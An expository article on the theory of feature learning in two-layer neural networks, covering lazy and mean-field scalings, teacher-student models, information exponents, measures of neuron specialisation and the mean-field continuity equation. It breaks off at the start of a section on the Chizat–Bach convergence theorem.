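# Mean-field and gradient-flow theories of feature learning in two-layer networks at finite width

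## Two-layer networks, gradient flow and two ways to scale width

A two-layer neural network takes an input vector x with d coordinates, feeds it to m hidden neurons side by side, and adds up what comes out:

f(x) = α · [a₁σ(w₁·x) + a₂σ(w₂·x) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x)]

A neuron here means one hidden unit with its input weight vector wⱼ and output weight aⱼ. The activation σ is a fixed nonlinear function, often the ReLU, σ(z) = max(z, 0). The width m is the number of neurons, and the scale factor α depends only on m. Training starts from random weights and adjusts the wⱼ and, in many set-ups, the aⱼ.

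During training, many neurons often turn towards one particular feature of the task, such as a direction in input space on which the labels depend. Theorists call this specialisation when describing an individual neuron. Feature learning is the wider term for any change in the hidden neurons that alters which functions the network represents easily. The mathematics is simplest for infinitely many neurons, but real networks have a finite number m, and much of the difficulty is in extending the results to them.

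### Losses and gradient flow

Training lowers a loss, such as the squared loss ½(f(x) − y)² for a single example with label y. Classifiers with labels y = ±1 more often use the cross-entropy loss, log(1 + exp(−y·f(x))), which approaches zero but never reaches it as the output grows in the correct direction. The population loss is the average over the data distribution, and the empirical loss is the average over n training examples. A theorem about one does not automatically apply to the other, because a wide network can bring the empirical loss to zero and still predict badly on new inputs. Theorists often avoid this problem by assuming online training, where every step uses a fresh example and so follows the population gradient on average. Zhou, Barbier and Goldt (2026), in *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*, call this close to current practice for large language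 models, whose training uses most inputs only once or twice.

Write θ for all the weights together and L for the loss. Gradient descent with step size ε repeats the update

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − ε∇L(θₖ), or equivalently (θₖ₊₁ − θₖ)/ε = −∇L(θₖ).

Now count time as t = kε and let ε shrink to zero. The left side turns into a derivative, and the result is gradient flow:

dθ/dt = −∇L(θ).

By the chain rule, dL/dt = −|∇L|², so the loss never rises along the flow, whereas gradient descent with a large step can increase it. In *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023) treat gradient flow as a good approximation to ordinary and stochastic gradient descent when the step size is about an inverse power of d, but they warn that continuous-time dynamics in general need not match any practical algorithm.

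For the two-layer network with squared loss, the flow of one neuron's input weights is

dwⱼ/dt = −α aⱼ E[(f(x) − y) σ′(wⱼ·x) x],

where E averages over the data. The other neurons enter this equation only through the output f(x). The factor α in front sets the neuron's speed.

### The lazy and the mean-field scaling

Suppose first that α = 1/√m. The output weights start with random signs, so a sum of m terms of size 1 has typical size √m, and multiplying by α makes the output of order 1. Each neuron moves by about 1/√m in a unit of time. Its contribution to the output is also scaled by 1/√m, so that contribution changes by about 1/m, and m such changes in the same direction add up to order 1. The network can therefore fit its data while each neuron moves very little.

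Suppose instead that α = 1/m. The gradient for each neuron is now of order 1/m, and theorists compensate by multiplying the learning rate by m, which amounts to measuring time in units of m. Each neuron then moves by order 1 in a unit of rescaled time. With m = 10,000 the orders of magnitude are:

| | α = 1/√m | α = 1/m, time rescaled by m |
|---|---|---|
| Output at the start | 1 | 0.01 |
| Movement of one neuron in unit time | 0.01 | 1 |
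| Resulting change in output from that neuron | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Change in output from all neurons | 1 | 1 |

One neuron has the same effect on the output in both columns, but it moves a different distance to produce that effect. *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength* (Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues, 2024) derives the same two orders, 1/√m and 1, for the movement of hidden activations in deeper networks.

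When neurons barely move, a first-order Taylor expansion around the starting weights θ₀ describes the network well: f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + (θ − θ₀)·∇f(x; θ₀). The gradients at θ₀ act as fixed features, and training changes only their coefficients. This is a kernel method, and Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) named the regime lazy training in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*. They showed that, for networks initialized with independent random neurons whose outputs average to zero, the quantity that controls the departure from the linear approximation is at most 1/√m + 1/(mα), up to a constant. With α = 1/√m, this expression equals 0.02 at m = 10,000 and keeps falling as the network widens. With α = 1/m, the second term equals 1 at every width. Training therefore becomes lazy at large width under every scaling for which mα grows without limit, and α = 1/m is the critical case.

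Lazy training comes from the scale of a model's output rather than from width itself. Chizat and colleagues showed that essentially any smooth model whose output starts at zero becomes lazy when multiplied by a large enough constant. In one experiment, they trained a two-layer ReLU network on labels generated by three fixed neurons. With small initial weights, the network's neurons came to point in the same directions as those three. When the initial weights were large, the neurons barely moved before the network fitted the training data, and in 100 dimensions its error on new data was higher.

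The 1/m choice leads to the mean-field limit, in which a time-varying probability distribution over neurons replaces the list of neurons. For one hidden layer, *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) notes that this scaling coincides with the maximal-update parameterisation (μP), a recipe for preserving feature learning as networks widen. The same paper disputes the common claim that lazy networks learn no features at all, arguing that many tiny movements have a large joint effect. This is fair for the network as a whole, but an individual neuron in the lazy limit still learns very little, since one that moves by 0.01 keeps essentially its random initial direction. Under the 1/m scaling, by contrast, almost all neurons moved significantly and contributed to the fit in the unlimited-data simulations of *The Quenching-Activation Behavior of the Gradient Descent Dynamics for Two-layer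 Neural Network* (2020).

At a fixed finite width, the two scalings differ only in the value of one parameter. Atanasov and colleagues wrote the output factor as 1/(γm) and varied γ from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁵. For m = 10,000, the 1/√m network corresponds to γ = 0.01. In their experiments, γ = 0.001, or even 0.01, was small enough to produce lazy behaviour on essentially every task.

### Teachers, students and Gaussian inputs

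In the teacher-student setting, a fixed network, the teacher, generates the labels, and a second network, the student, trains to reproduce them. The teacher's neurons define the features, so one can check whether a student neuron has found one. Inputs usually have d independent standard Gaussian coordinates. The overlap r between a student neuron and a teacher neuron is the inner product of their weight vectors after scaling both to length 1. Two random directions in d dimensions have an overlap of about 1/√d, so for d = 10,000 a student neuron starts near r = 0.01, and specialising means increasing r to order 1.

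Gaussian inputs are a strong assumption. In return they make exact formulas available through the Hermite polynomials:

He₁(z) = z, He₂(z) = z² − 1, He₃(z) = z³ − 3z, He₄(z) = z⁴ − 6z² + 3, and so on.

Under a Gaussian average, Hermite polynomials of different degree are uncorrelated. Dividing Heₖ by √(k!) gives a version hₖ with mean square 1, and any reasonable activation has an expansion σ(z) = Σₖ cₖhₖ(z) with coefficients cₖ = E[σ(z)hₖ(z)]. What makes the expansion so useful is a fact about two directions at once. If unit vectors w and u have overlap r, then the average of hₖ(w·x)hₖ(u·x) is exactly rᵏ. The mean squared difference between a student neuron σ(w·x) and a teacher neuron σ(u·x) is therefore

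2 Σₖ cₖ²(1 − rᵏ).

The loss on a sphere in d dimensions is now a function of one number, r. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020) built their analysis in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* on this formula. Near r = 0 the lowest power of r dominates, and they call its degree, the smallest k ≥ 1 with cₖ ≠ 0, the information exponent. If the label is He₄(x₁), a function of one coordinate, then no linear, quadratic or cubic polynomial of the input correlates with it, and the exponent is 4. ReLU and the sigmoid have exponent 1, and z² and |z| have exponent 2. Subtracting 3z from z³ raises the exponent from 1 to 3.

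The exponent determines how long a neuron lingers near its random start. Leaving out constants, and a factor 1 − r² that matters only near the end, the overlap grows as dr/dt = rᵏ⁻¹. Solving this from r = 0.01 to r = 0.5 gives these times:

| Information exponent k | Time to reach r = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 98 |
| 4 | 4,998 |

For online stochastic gradient descent, Ben Arous and colleagues proved that the number of examples needed grows like d for k = 1, d log d for k = 2 and dᵏ⁻¹ for k ≥ 3, up to further logarithmic factors. For k ≥ 2, the initial search uses almost all the data. In their simulations at d = 3,000, runs that began at an overlap of 0.5 converged quickly for both z² and z³ − 3z, and the two differed only when runs began at random.

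The information exponent governs gradient flow on the population squared loss, the setting of much of the theory, but it does not measure how hard a target is for every method. Transforming the labels before fitting can lower it, and Bruna and Hsu (2025), in *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models*, describe algorithms that recover the relevant directions of any fixed polynomial, including He₄, from a number of examples nearly linear in d. *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (2024) showed that even some variants of stochastic gradient descent on a two-layer network are not limited by the exponent.

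Targets that depend on several directions need a further notion, the leap exponent. *SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) defines it by ordering the Hermite terms of the target and adding up, for each term, the degrees of the coordinates that no earlier term contained. The leap is the largest of these sums, under the ordering that makes it smallest. For y = x₁ + He₂(x₂), the linear term introduces x₁ with degree 1 and the quadratic term introduces x₂ with degree 2, so the leap is 2. For y = x₁ + x₁x₂, the leap is 1, because once neurons respond to x₁, the product supplies a signal that is linear in x₂.

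A function's leap can depend on the choice of axes. The function x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ has leap 1 in its original coordinates. In the rotated coordinates u = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and v = (x₁ − x₂)/√2 it becomes √2·u + ½(u² − v²), which has leap 2 because v occurs only as a square. For Gaussian inputs, Abbe and colleagues therefore use the largest leap over all rotations.

They conjecture that online training needs about d^(leap − 1) steps, and never fewer than about d. They prove this only for smooth activations, a restricted class of targets, and a modified procedure that trains the two layers one after the other. In their simulation, they trained both layers in the ordinary way, with 300 neurons and 100 inputs of ±1, on a target with leaps of 4, 4 and 5 after its first term. The loss fell in stages, with long plateaus between them.

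### How fast a small error can grow

Those plateaus are a problem for anyone who wants to replace a finite network by its infinite limit, because small discrepancies have time to build up. The standard tool for bounding them is Grönwall's inequality. Suppose an error e(t) ≥ 0 can grow at a rate of at most L times its present size, so that de/dt ≤ L·e. Then

e(t) ≤ e(0)·exp(Lt).

The proof is that the derivative of e(t)·exp(−Lt) is never positive, so this product never exceeds its starting value. In a network, L bounds how sharply a neuron's velocity changes when the neurons shift slightly.

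With L = 1 and m = 10,000, an average over 10,000 random neurons differs from the infinite-width average by about 1/√m = 0.01. Treating this as the initial error gives a bound of 0.01·exp(t). Strictly, the neurons of the two systems start together and the sampling error δ separates them, which gives (δ/L)(exp(Lt) − 1), but the two bounds are nearly the same after the first few units of time. The simpler bound is 0.027 at t = 1 and 0.5 at t = 3.9, when a target with information exponent 2 reaches overlap 0.5. At t = 10 it is 220, which is useless because two unit vectors are never more than 2 apart.

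Adding neurons keeps the bound useful only for short times. To keep it below 0.1 at time t, the width must be at least 100·exp(2t). For exponent 2 that means 250,000 neurons, or 25d, which is large but possible. For exponent 4, with t near 5,000, the required width has more than 4,300 digits. Glasgow, Wu and Bruna (2025) point out in *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time* that bounds of this type are informative only up to times of order log d, while learning a low-dimensional target often takes time that grows as a power of d. Grönwall's inequality gives a worst-case bound. Where the loss surface curves upwards around a neuron, as it may near a teacher direction, nearby trajectories draw together and the true error can shrink, but it is hard to prove that this happens often enough.

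A guarantee for a finite network may also cover only the training loss, not what individual neurons learn. In *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues (2026) bound the expected training loss of finite networks under noisy training, without requiring the weights to stay near their initial values. Many arrangements of neurons can give a low loss, including ones in which several neurons duplicate one another or some never leave their random initial directions. This leaves the narrower and harder question of what one can prove about an individual neuron when m is finite.

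## What it means for a neuron to specialise

Proving something about an individual neuron first requires a list of features. In the teacher-student setting, these are the teacher's neurons, with unit weight vectors u₁, …, u_K. A student neuron with weight vector w is specialised to feature k if its overlap with u_k is close to 1 and clearly larger than its overlap with every other feature. When the sign of w makes no difference, as with the activation z², the definition uses the absolute value of the overlap instead.

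Dropping either condition can count neurons as specialised when they are not. *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines*, on two-layer networks with fixed output weights, uses only the comparison and counts a student neuron as specialised when its overlap with exactly one teacher neuron exceeds the rest. In 10,000 dimensions, a random neuron with overlaps of 0.02 and 0.01 would pass. The size condition alone is enough when the features are perpendicular, because the squared overlaps then add up to at most 1, so an overlap of 0.9 leaves at most 0.44 for any other feature. But if two teacher neurons are only 20° apart, the direction halfway between them has an overlap of cos 10° = 0.985 with both.

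Some features are planes rather than single directions, and for these the overlap is the length of w's projection onto the plane divided by the length of w.

### Movement, the relevant subspace and low loss

A neuron that starts in a random direction in high dimension has to move to specialise, but it can move a long way without specialising. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons*, studied a teacher and a student with two ReLU neurons each, on Gaussian inputs. For teacher neurons at most 90° apart, they classified every stationary point of the population loss at which both student neurons are nonzero. At some of these points, both student neurons lie on the bisector, the direction of the average teacher neuron. If the teacher neurons are perpendicular and the student neurons have equal length, each student neuron has length 0.755 at such a point. A neuron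 that starts at length 0.01 must grow about 75-fold to get there, yet its overlap with each teacher neuron is then 0.707, so it has specialised to neither.

A network recovers the relevant subspace when its students' weight vectors together span the plane of the two teachers. The two students on the bisector do not span this plane, because they lie along the same line within it. Students along u₁ + u₂ and u₁ − u₂ do span it, but when the teachers are perpendicular, each student's overlap with each teacher has magnitude 0.707, so neither student has specialised. Much of the theory of feature learning concerns subspace recovery, which is a weaker property than specialisation.

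A large drop in the loss also doesn't show that neurons have specialised. With perpendicular teachers, the population loss ½E[(f(x) − y)²] is 0.659 for a network that outputs zero and 0.089 when both neurons lie on the bisector. The loss has therefore fallen by 87% before either neuron aligns more closely with one teacher than the other. Zhou and colleagues found a similar order of events in networks whose width grows in proportion to d. The student first learned the linear and quadratic parts of the teacher's function, while individual overlaps stayed near 1/√d, the size expected by chance.

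A network can also reach low loss with or without specialising, depending on its initial weights. In *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation*, Jarvis, Lee and colleagues (2025) chose initial weights for which a ReLU student specialised and a sigmoidal student did not, reversing an earlier finding that had been attributed to the activation function. They also trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses images into a few internal variables, and varied the relative scale of the initial weights in its early and last layers. The reconstruction loss hardly changed, but with smaller early weights the internal variables separated the factors of the images better. Those variables are not hidden neurons of a two-layer network, so this result supports the point only indirectly.

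### Measures of specialisation

The numbering of hidden neurons is arbitrary, so students and teachers have to be matched before anyone can compare them. Zhou and colleagues take the one-to-one matching with the largest total overlap. Suppose the overlaps are:

| | Teacher 1 | Teacher 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Student 2 | 0.95 | 0.20 |

Matching by number gives an average of 0.15, and swapping the students gives 0.925. However, the average doesn't show how well each neuron matches. An average of 0.5 could mean that half the neurons match perfectly and the rest not at all, or that every neuron scores 0.5.

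When the student network is wider than the teacher, one-to-one matching leaves some student neurons unmatched. *Student Specialization in Deep ReLU Networks With Finite Width and Input Dimension (2019)* finds the best-matching student neuron for each teacher neuron and averages the match scores over the teacher neurons. This average could be close to 1 for a student with 1,000 neurons and a teacher with two, even if 998 of the student's neurons remained random. To describe the student's neurons, it is better to find the best-matching teacher neuron for each one and report the whole distribution of scores.

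That measure also compares activations rather than weights. For standard Gaussian inputs, the overlap of w and u equals the correlation between w·x and u·x, but for other inputs they can differ widely. If x₁ and x₂ have correlation 0.9, a neuron that reads only x₁ and a neuron that reads only x₂ have overlap 0, but the inputs to their activation functions have correlation 0.9. *Modelling the influence of data structure on learning in neural networks (2019)*, which deals with structured inputs, therefore describes specialisation through these correlations.

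**Fourier coefficients.** In modular addition the network receives two numbers x and y between 0 and p − 1 and has to output the remainder of x + y after division by p. Each neuron has one input weight for each of the p numbers. A discrete Fourier transform writes this list of weights as a constant plus cosines of (p − 1)/2 frequencies, each with a magnitude αₖ and a phase. The features are the frequencies, and each one is a plane spanned by a cosine and a sine. To track how concentrated a neuron is, He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, use the inverse participation ratio, which for the magnitudes is

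IPR = (α₁⁴ + α₂⁴ + …) / (α₁² + α₂² + …)².

Magnitudes (1, 0, 0, 0) give 1, (3, 1, 0, 0) give 82/100 = 0.82, and (1, 1, 1, 1) give 4/16 = 0.25. The reciprocal is roughly the number of frequencies in use. Random weights score above zero. With p = 23 there are 11 frequencies, and independent Gaussian weights average 2/12 ≈ 0.17. The formula takes magnitudes because if the cosine and sine coefficients were entered separately, a pure frequency with a phase of 45° would score only 0.5.

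He and colleagues trained 512 ReLU neurons on this task with p = 23. Every neuron ended with a single dominant frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11 frequencies, with about 47 neurons for each. Neurons that shared a frequency had different phases, spread evenly around the circle. They also proved that, for a quadratic activation, a balanced spread of phases cancels most of the error in each neuron's output.

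**Clusters.** Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026), in *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, drew inputs from 25 clusters in 60 dimensions. Within cluster c, with mean μ_c, the label depended on a single direction v_c. The feature is the plane spanned by μ_c and v_c, and because these vectors are perpendicular and of length 1, the score of a neuron for cluster c is

S_c = √((w·μ_c)² + (w·v_c)²) / |w|.

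A neuron counts as specialised if its largest score is at least 0.9. Take two clusters in four dimensions, with the means along the first two axes and the predictive directions along the last two. The vector (3, 1, 4, 0) scores 5/√26 = 0.98 for cluster 1, so it is specialised. The vector (3, 0, 0, 4) combines the mean of cluster 1 with the predictive direction of cluster 2, and its largest score is 0.8, so it is not specialised. One weakness of the score is that (1, 0, 0, 0) scores 1, although this neuron detects its cluster but does not respond to the direction that determines the label.

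Abedsoltan and colleagues started from 4,096 neurons and kept only the active ones, the smallest set that accounted for 99.9% of total importance. They also measured the share of a specialised neuron's squared activation that came from its own cluster.

| Activation | Active neurons | Specialised, % of active | Specialised, number | Of these, respond mostly to their own cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
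| ReLU | 3,879 | 15.7% | 609 | 66% |
| GELU | 431 | 77.7% | 335 | 46% |
| ReGLU | 406 | 44.3% | 180 | 96% |
| SwiGLU | 249 | 57.7% | 144 | 72% |

Neurons with randomly re-oriented weights almost never reached the threshold, so chance does not explain these figures. The network with GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, has by far the highest percentage of specialised neurons, but the ReLU network has nearly twice as many, so the comparison depends on the denominator. More than half of the specialised GELU neurons drew most of their activation from other clusters, so aligned weights do not guarantee a selective response.

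Two student neurons may both equal the same teacher neuron, each with half its output weight. Both have overlap 1, so both are specialised by the definition above. Jarvis and colleagues use the word differently, for networks that rely on few neurons. One of their measures divides the sizes of the output weights by their sum and takes the entropy of the resulting fractions pⱼ, −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ. It is 0.69 for the shared pair, the maximum for two neurons, and 0 if one neuron has all the output weight. A result about specialisation can therefore hold in one sense and fail in the other.

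### Four strengths of claim

Theorems and experiments on specialisation differ in how many neurons they cover.

| Claim about | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Every neuron | For almost every random start, all m neurons specialise | Li and colleagues, for m = 2 |
| A positive fraction | At least c·m neurons specialise, where c > 0 does not shrink as m grows | Zhou and colleagues' account of wide networks |
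| The distribution | The neurons, taken as a population, approach a known distribution | He and colleagues, for the phases as m → ∞ |
| The output | The function or its loss is close to the target | Tsipory and colleagues' bound on the training loss |

Even if any given neuron is very likely to specialise, it may be unlikely that all of them do. If each neuron fails to specialise with probability 0.001, independently of the others, then in a network with m = 10,000 neurons about ten fail on average, and the chance that none fails is about 1 in 22,000. For all the neurons to specialise with high probability, each one's failure probability has to be well below 1/m.

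A claim about the distribution of neurons can show what fraction of them specialise. If the limiting distribution has 30% of its mass near a feature, then about 30% of the neurons in a wide enough network specialise to it. Such a claim cannot show that every neuron specialises, because 100 exceptions among 10,000 neurons change the distribution by only 1%, and random sampling alone produces errors of about that size.

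### When the output determines the neurons

A claim about the output implies nothing about single neurons unless the function determines them. With the quadratic activation it does not:

x₁² + x₂² = ((x₁ + x₂)/√2)² + ((x₁ − x₂)/√2)².

When the activations are quadratic, even zero loss does not imply specialisation. If the teacher's two neurons compute x₁² and x₂², and the student's compute the squares of the same coordinates rotated by 45°, the loss is exactly zero, but every overlap between a student neuron and a teacher neuron is 0.707 in size. The same holds for any number of neurons. If W is the matrix whose rows are the weight vectors wⱼ, the sum of the squares (wⱼ·x)² equals xᵀWᵀWx, and replacing W by OW, where O is any rotation, leaves WᵀW unchanged. Rotation does change a sum of fourth powers. At the point (1, 0), for example, x₁⁴ + x₂⁴ equals 1, but the rotated version equals ½.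 In the wide networks of Zhou and colleagues, the terms of degree three and above likewise drive specialisation.

In *Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions and Identifiability of Deep Neural Networks*, Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) call weights identifiable if all other weights that give the same function differ only in the order of the neurons. They consider networks with one hidden layer of m neurons, no biases, and a polynomial activation that vanishes at zero and has degree at least 7m². For all but exceptional polynomials of this kind, the weights are identifiable exactly when no neuron has all-zero input or output weights and no two neurons have the same input weights. The degree condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it is far from practice, since it requires degree 700 for ten hidden neurons.

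With common activations, some changes to a neuron's weights leave the network's function the same. Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), flipping the signs of both the input and output weights of a tanh neuron is one such change. *Neural network identifiability for a family of sigmoidal nonlinearities (2019)* describes a theorem of Charles Fefferman that, under generic conditions, tanh networks with the same function differ only by such sign changes. For a ReLU neuron, multiplying the input weights by a positive constant and dividing the output weight by the same constant preserves the function and does not affect the overlap. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, proved that reordering neurons and rescaling them in this way are the only changes that preserve the function for a dense set of parameters, meaning that every network lies arbitrarily close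 to one in the set.

Exceptions arise from neurons that contribute nothing, from parallel neurons, and from the identity σ(z) − σ(−z) = z. The identity applies, for example, to three teacher neurons at 120° to one another in a plane, all with output weight 1. Their weight vectors sum to zero, so reversing all three leaves the function unchanged. A student with these reversed weights has zero loss, but its largest overlap with any teacher neuron is 0.5. Such a coincidence requires an exact relation between the weights, which a teacher with random weights will not satisfy.

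A student wider than its teacher, however, is always among the exceptions when it fits exactly. If the teacher has one neuron and the student has 10,000, a single student neuron can reproduce the teacher while the others have zero output weight or cancel in pairs. The specialised fraction is then 1 in 10,000 at zero loss. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, worked out how far this freedom extends. For ReLU networks, the reason is that the function has a crease wherever w·x changes sign for a neuron that affects the output. Some neuron has to produce each crease, so an exact fit requires at least one student neuron along each such teacher direction, up to sign, but it doesn't require the surplus neurons to align with any of them. Theiss and colleagues also gave conditions under which choosing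 the weights of smallest norm removes the ambiguity in how similar the network's internal representations of different inputs are.

All of these results assume that the two functions are exactly equal, but training stops at a positive loss. For the two teachers 20° apart, a ReLU student with both neurons on the bisector has a loss of 0.0011, compared with 0.97 for a network that outputs zero. Proving that a small loss implies specialised neurons requires a lower bound on how much the loss rises when the neurons leave the teacher directions, and that bound weakens as the teachers move closer together.

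## The mean-field limit: neurons as a distribution

The mean-field limit can replace the list of neurons with a distribution because a network's output doesn't depend on the order of its neurons. Four groups worked out the limit independently in 2018: Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (*A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*), Chizat and Bach (*On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*), Grant Rotskoff and Eric Vanden-Eijnden, and Justin Sirignano and Konstantinos Spiliopoulos. Chizat and Bach treated gradient flow with any smooth convex loss and used the limit mainly to prove a theorem about global minima. The other three groups focused on the squared loss and on how closely stochastic gradient descent follows the limit.

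### Deriving the equation

Write ω = (a, w) for the weights of one neuron and φ(ω; x) = aσ(w·x) for what it computes. Under the 1/m scaling, the network's output is the average of φ over its neurons. Now place a mass of 1/m at the position of each neuron and call the resulting distribution ρ. The output becomes

f_ρ(x) = ∫ φ(ω; x) dρ(ω),

which makes sense for a smooth density as well as for m separate points.

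For the squared loss, multiplying out the square leaves a constant, a term for each neuron and a term for each pair:

L(ρ) = ½E[y²] + ∫ V(ω) dρ(ω) + ½ ∫∫ U(ω, ω′) dρ(ω) dρ(ω′),

with V(ω) = −E[y φ(ω; x)] and U(ω, ω′) = E[φ(ω; x) φ(ω′; x)]. The V term draws neurons towards functions that correlate with the labels, and the U term drives apart neurons that compute similar functions. Differentiating with respect to one neuron's weights, and multiplying by m as the time rescaling requires, gives its velocity:

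v(ω; ρ) = −∇Ψ(ω; ρ), where Ψ(ω; ρ) = V(ω) + ∫ U(ω, ω′) dρ(ω′) = E[(f_ρ(x) − y) φ(ω; x)].

All the neurons therefore move downhill on a single landscape Ψ, which changes as they move. A neuron's velocity depends only on its own position and the distribution of all the neurons.

To get an equation for ρ, take any smooth function g and follow its average over the neurons. By the chain rule,

d/dt ∫ g dρ = ∫ ∇g(ω)·v(ω; ρ) dρ(ω).

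This holds for every g exactly when ρ satisfies the continuity equation,

∂ρ/∂t = −div(ρ v(·; ρ)).

The continuity equation expresses conservation of mass: the number of neurons in a region changes only when neurons cross its boundary.

*Mean-field theory of two-layers neural networks* (2019) explains that the distribution of a finite network's neurons already solves the equation exactly, for any width m. Infinite width changes only the initial condition, replacing m random points with the distribution ρ₀ they were drawn from. Chizat and Bach proved that if the starting distributions approach ρ₀ as m grows, then the distributions at later times approach the solution that starts from ρ₀. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks* (2020) states that this convergence is uniform over any bounded time interval. For online stochastic gradient descent over a fixed time,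 Mei and colleagues found that the limit is accurate once m is much larger than the number D of weights per neuron and the step size is much smaller than 1/D.

The limit is itself a gradient flow, provided that one measures distance between distributions by how far neurons have to travel. The Wasserstein distance W₂(ρ, ρ′) is the smallest root-mean-square distance that the neurons must move to turn ρ into ρ′. Moving one neuron in a hundred by a distance of 1, for example, gives W₂ = √(1/100) = 0.1. Over a short time τ, the flow goes approximately to the distribution ρ that minimises

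L(ρ) + W₂(ρ, ρ_t)² / (2τ),

so it lowers the loss as much as it can for the distance travelled. This is why the literature calls it a Wasserstein gradient flow. Along it, dL/dt = −∫ |v|² dρ, and the loss stops falling only when every neuron has stopped.

### The path of a single neuron

In a finite network, each neuron influences the others and they influence it in return. In the limit, a single neuron has no mass, so ρ_t follows the same course whatever that neuron does. The neuron's path solves an ordinary differential equation,

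dω/dt = v(ω; ρ_t),

in which the rest of the network acts as a fixed, time-varying field. Its starting point therefore determines its whole path. Such a path is called a characteristic, and the distribution at time t is what results from moving every starting point of ρ₀ along its characteristic.

It follows that neurons that start independently stay independent and that, under the usual smoothness assumptions, two neurons with different starting points never meet in finite time. It also follows that the fraction of neurons specialised to a feature at time t is the probability, under ρ₀, of drawing a starting point from which a neuron is specialised to that feature at time t.

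The limit also leaves out the role of chance in finite networks. In a network of ten neurons, chance determines which neuron learns a feature first. When one does, the output changes by about a tenth of a neuron's full contribution, and the paths of the other nine change with it. In the limit, a neuron's path depends on the proportion of neurons that have learned the feature, and the chance element averages out.

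### Reducing the equation by symmetry

The continuity equation has as many variables as a neuron has weights, which is far too many to solve it on a grid. Symmetry can reduce this number. Mei and colleagues note that if rotating the inputs leaves the data and ρ₀ unchanged, ρ_t can keep the same symmetry, whereas a finite set of neurons cannot be unchanged by every rotation unless all their input weights are zero.

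A single-index target depends on the input only through one direction u. With Gaussian inputs, rotations about u leave the problem unchanged, so three numbers describe a neuron: its output weight, the component of w along u, and the length of the rest of w. If the output weight and the length of w are both fixed at 1, only the overlap r = w·u is left.

Suppose that teacher and student neurons both use the normalised Hermite polynomial hₖ as activation, with k at least 2, and that the target is y = hₖ(u·x). Two student neurons w and w′ then have correlation (w·w′)ᵏ. Averaged over rotations about u, this is close to (rr′)ᵏ when d is large. With M for the average of rᵏ over all neurons, Ψ becomes −(1 − M)rᵏ, and each neuron obeys

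dr/dt = k(1 − r²) rᵏ⁻¹ (1 − M).

This is the growth law for an isolated neuron multiplied by 1 − M, the part of the target still to be learned. The other neurons affect a neuron's growth only through this factor. The loss is ½(1 − M)². If half the neurons have reached r = 1 and the rest are still near 0, then M = 0.5, and the remaining neurons move at half speed.

For k = 3, the equation predicts that learning stalls. Its right-hand side is never negative, so overlaps never decrease. The half of the neurons that start with r > 0 approach r = 1, while the rest start with r < 0, rise towards 0 and, in this approximation, never cross it. M approaches 0.5 and the loss levels off at 0.125, a quarter of its initial value, with half the neurons specialised and half spread over directions perpendicular to u.

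Mei and colleagues tested reduced equations of this kind against simulations. In one task, the network had to distinguish two Gaussian clouds with the same centre but different spreads, so only the length of w mattered. With 800 neurons in 40 dimensions, histograms of this length closely matched the solution of a one-variable equation. In a harder version, the clouds differed only within a 60-dimensional subspace of a 320-dimensional input, and the network used ReLU neurons with trained offsets and output weights. A four-variable equation reproduced how the loss fell, including its long flat stretches. These results support using the limit to describe the population of neurons, at least over the times simulated, but they don't test the path of any particular neuron.

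### Convex loss, non-convex training

The loss is convex in the distribution ρ because the output f_ρ is linear in ρ and the squared loss is convex in the output. It is not convex in the weights. For example, a network with a one-dimensional input of variance 1 and two ReLU neurons with output weights fixed at 1 computes |x|/2 when its input weights are either (1, −1) or (−1, 1). If the target is |x|/2, both solutions have zero loss, but at their midpoint, (0, 0), the output is zero and the loss is 0.125. As distributions, the two solutions are identical, with half the mass at 1 and half at −1, so there is no barrier between them.

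Convexity does not guarantee that gradient flow reaches a global minimum, even though a convex function has no other local minima. Convexity concerns mixtures, and moving from ρ to a better distribution ρ′ through the mixtures (1 − λ)ρ + λρ′ removes neurons from some places and creates them in others. Gradient flow can only move neurons along continuous paths, and they "certainly do not teleport", as *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) puts it. While the neurons occupy two separate regions, the fraction in each region cannot change.

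The condition for stopping is therefore weaker than the condition for optimality. The flow stops when ∇Ψ = 0 at every position occupied by a neuron. At a global minimum, Ψ must also be no lower anywhere else than at the neurons. The stall for k = 3 meets only the stopping condition. There Ψ = −½r³, which is 0 for the neurons perpendicular to u and −½ at u. Moving some of these neurons to u would lower the loss, but the flow leaves them in place because ∇Ψ = 0 where they are.

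Mei and colleagues also constructed an example of failure that does not depend on such a special arrangement. They gave the neurons a bounded activation with a dip and no trainable output weights, and trained 800 of them to separate two Gaussian clouds in 320 dimensions. Two runs differed only in the typical initial length of the weight vectors (0.1 and 0.4). One ended with a low loss and the other with a high loss, and the reduced equation predicted both outcomes.

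### The Chizat–Bach theorem

Chizat and Bach proved that, under certain assumptions, the flow can converge only to a distribution that is a global minimum. Their argument is easiest to follow in the simplified form given by Petit, Poon and Peyré (2026) in *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models*.

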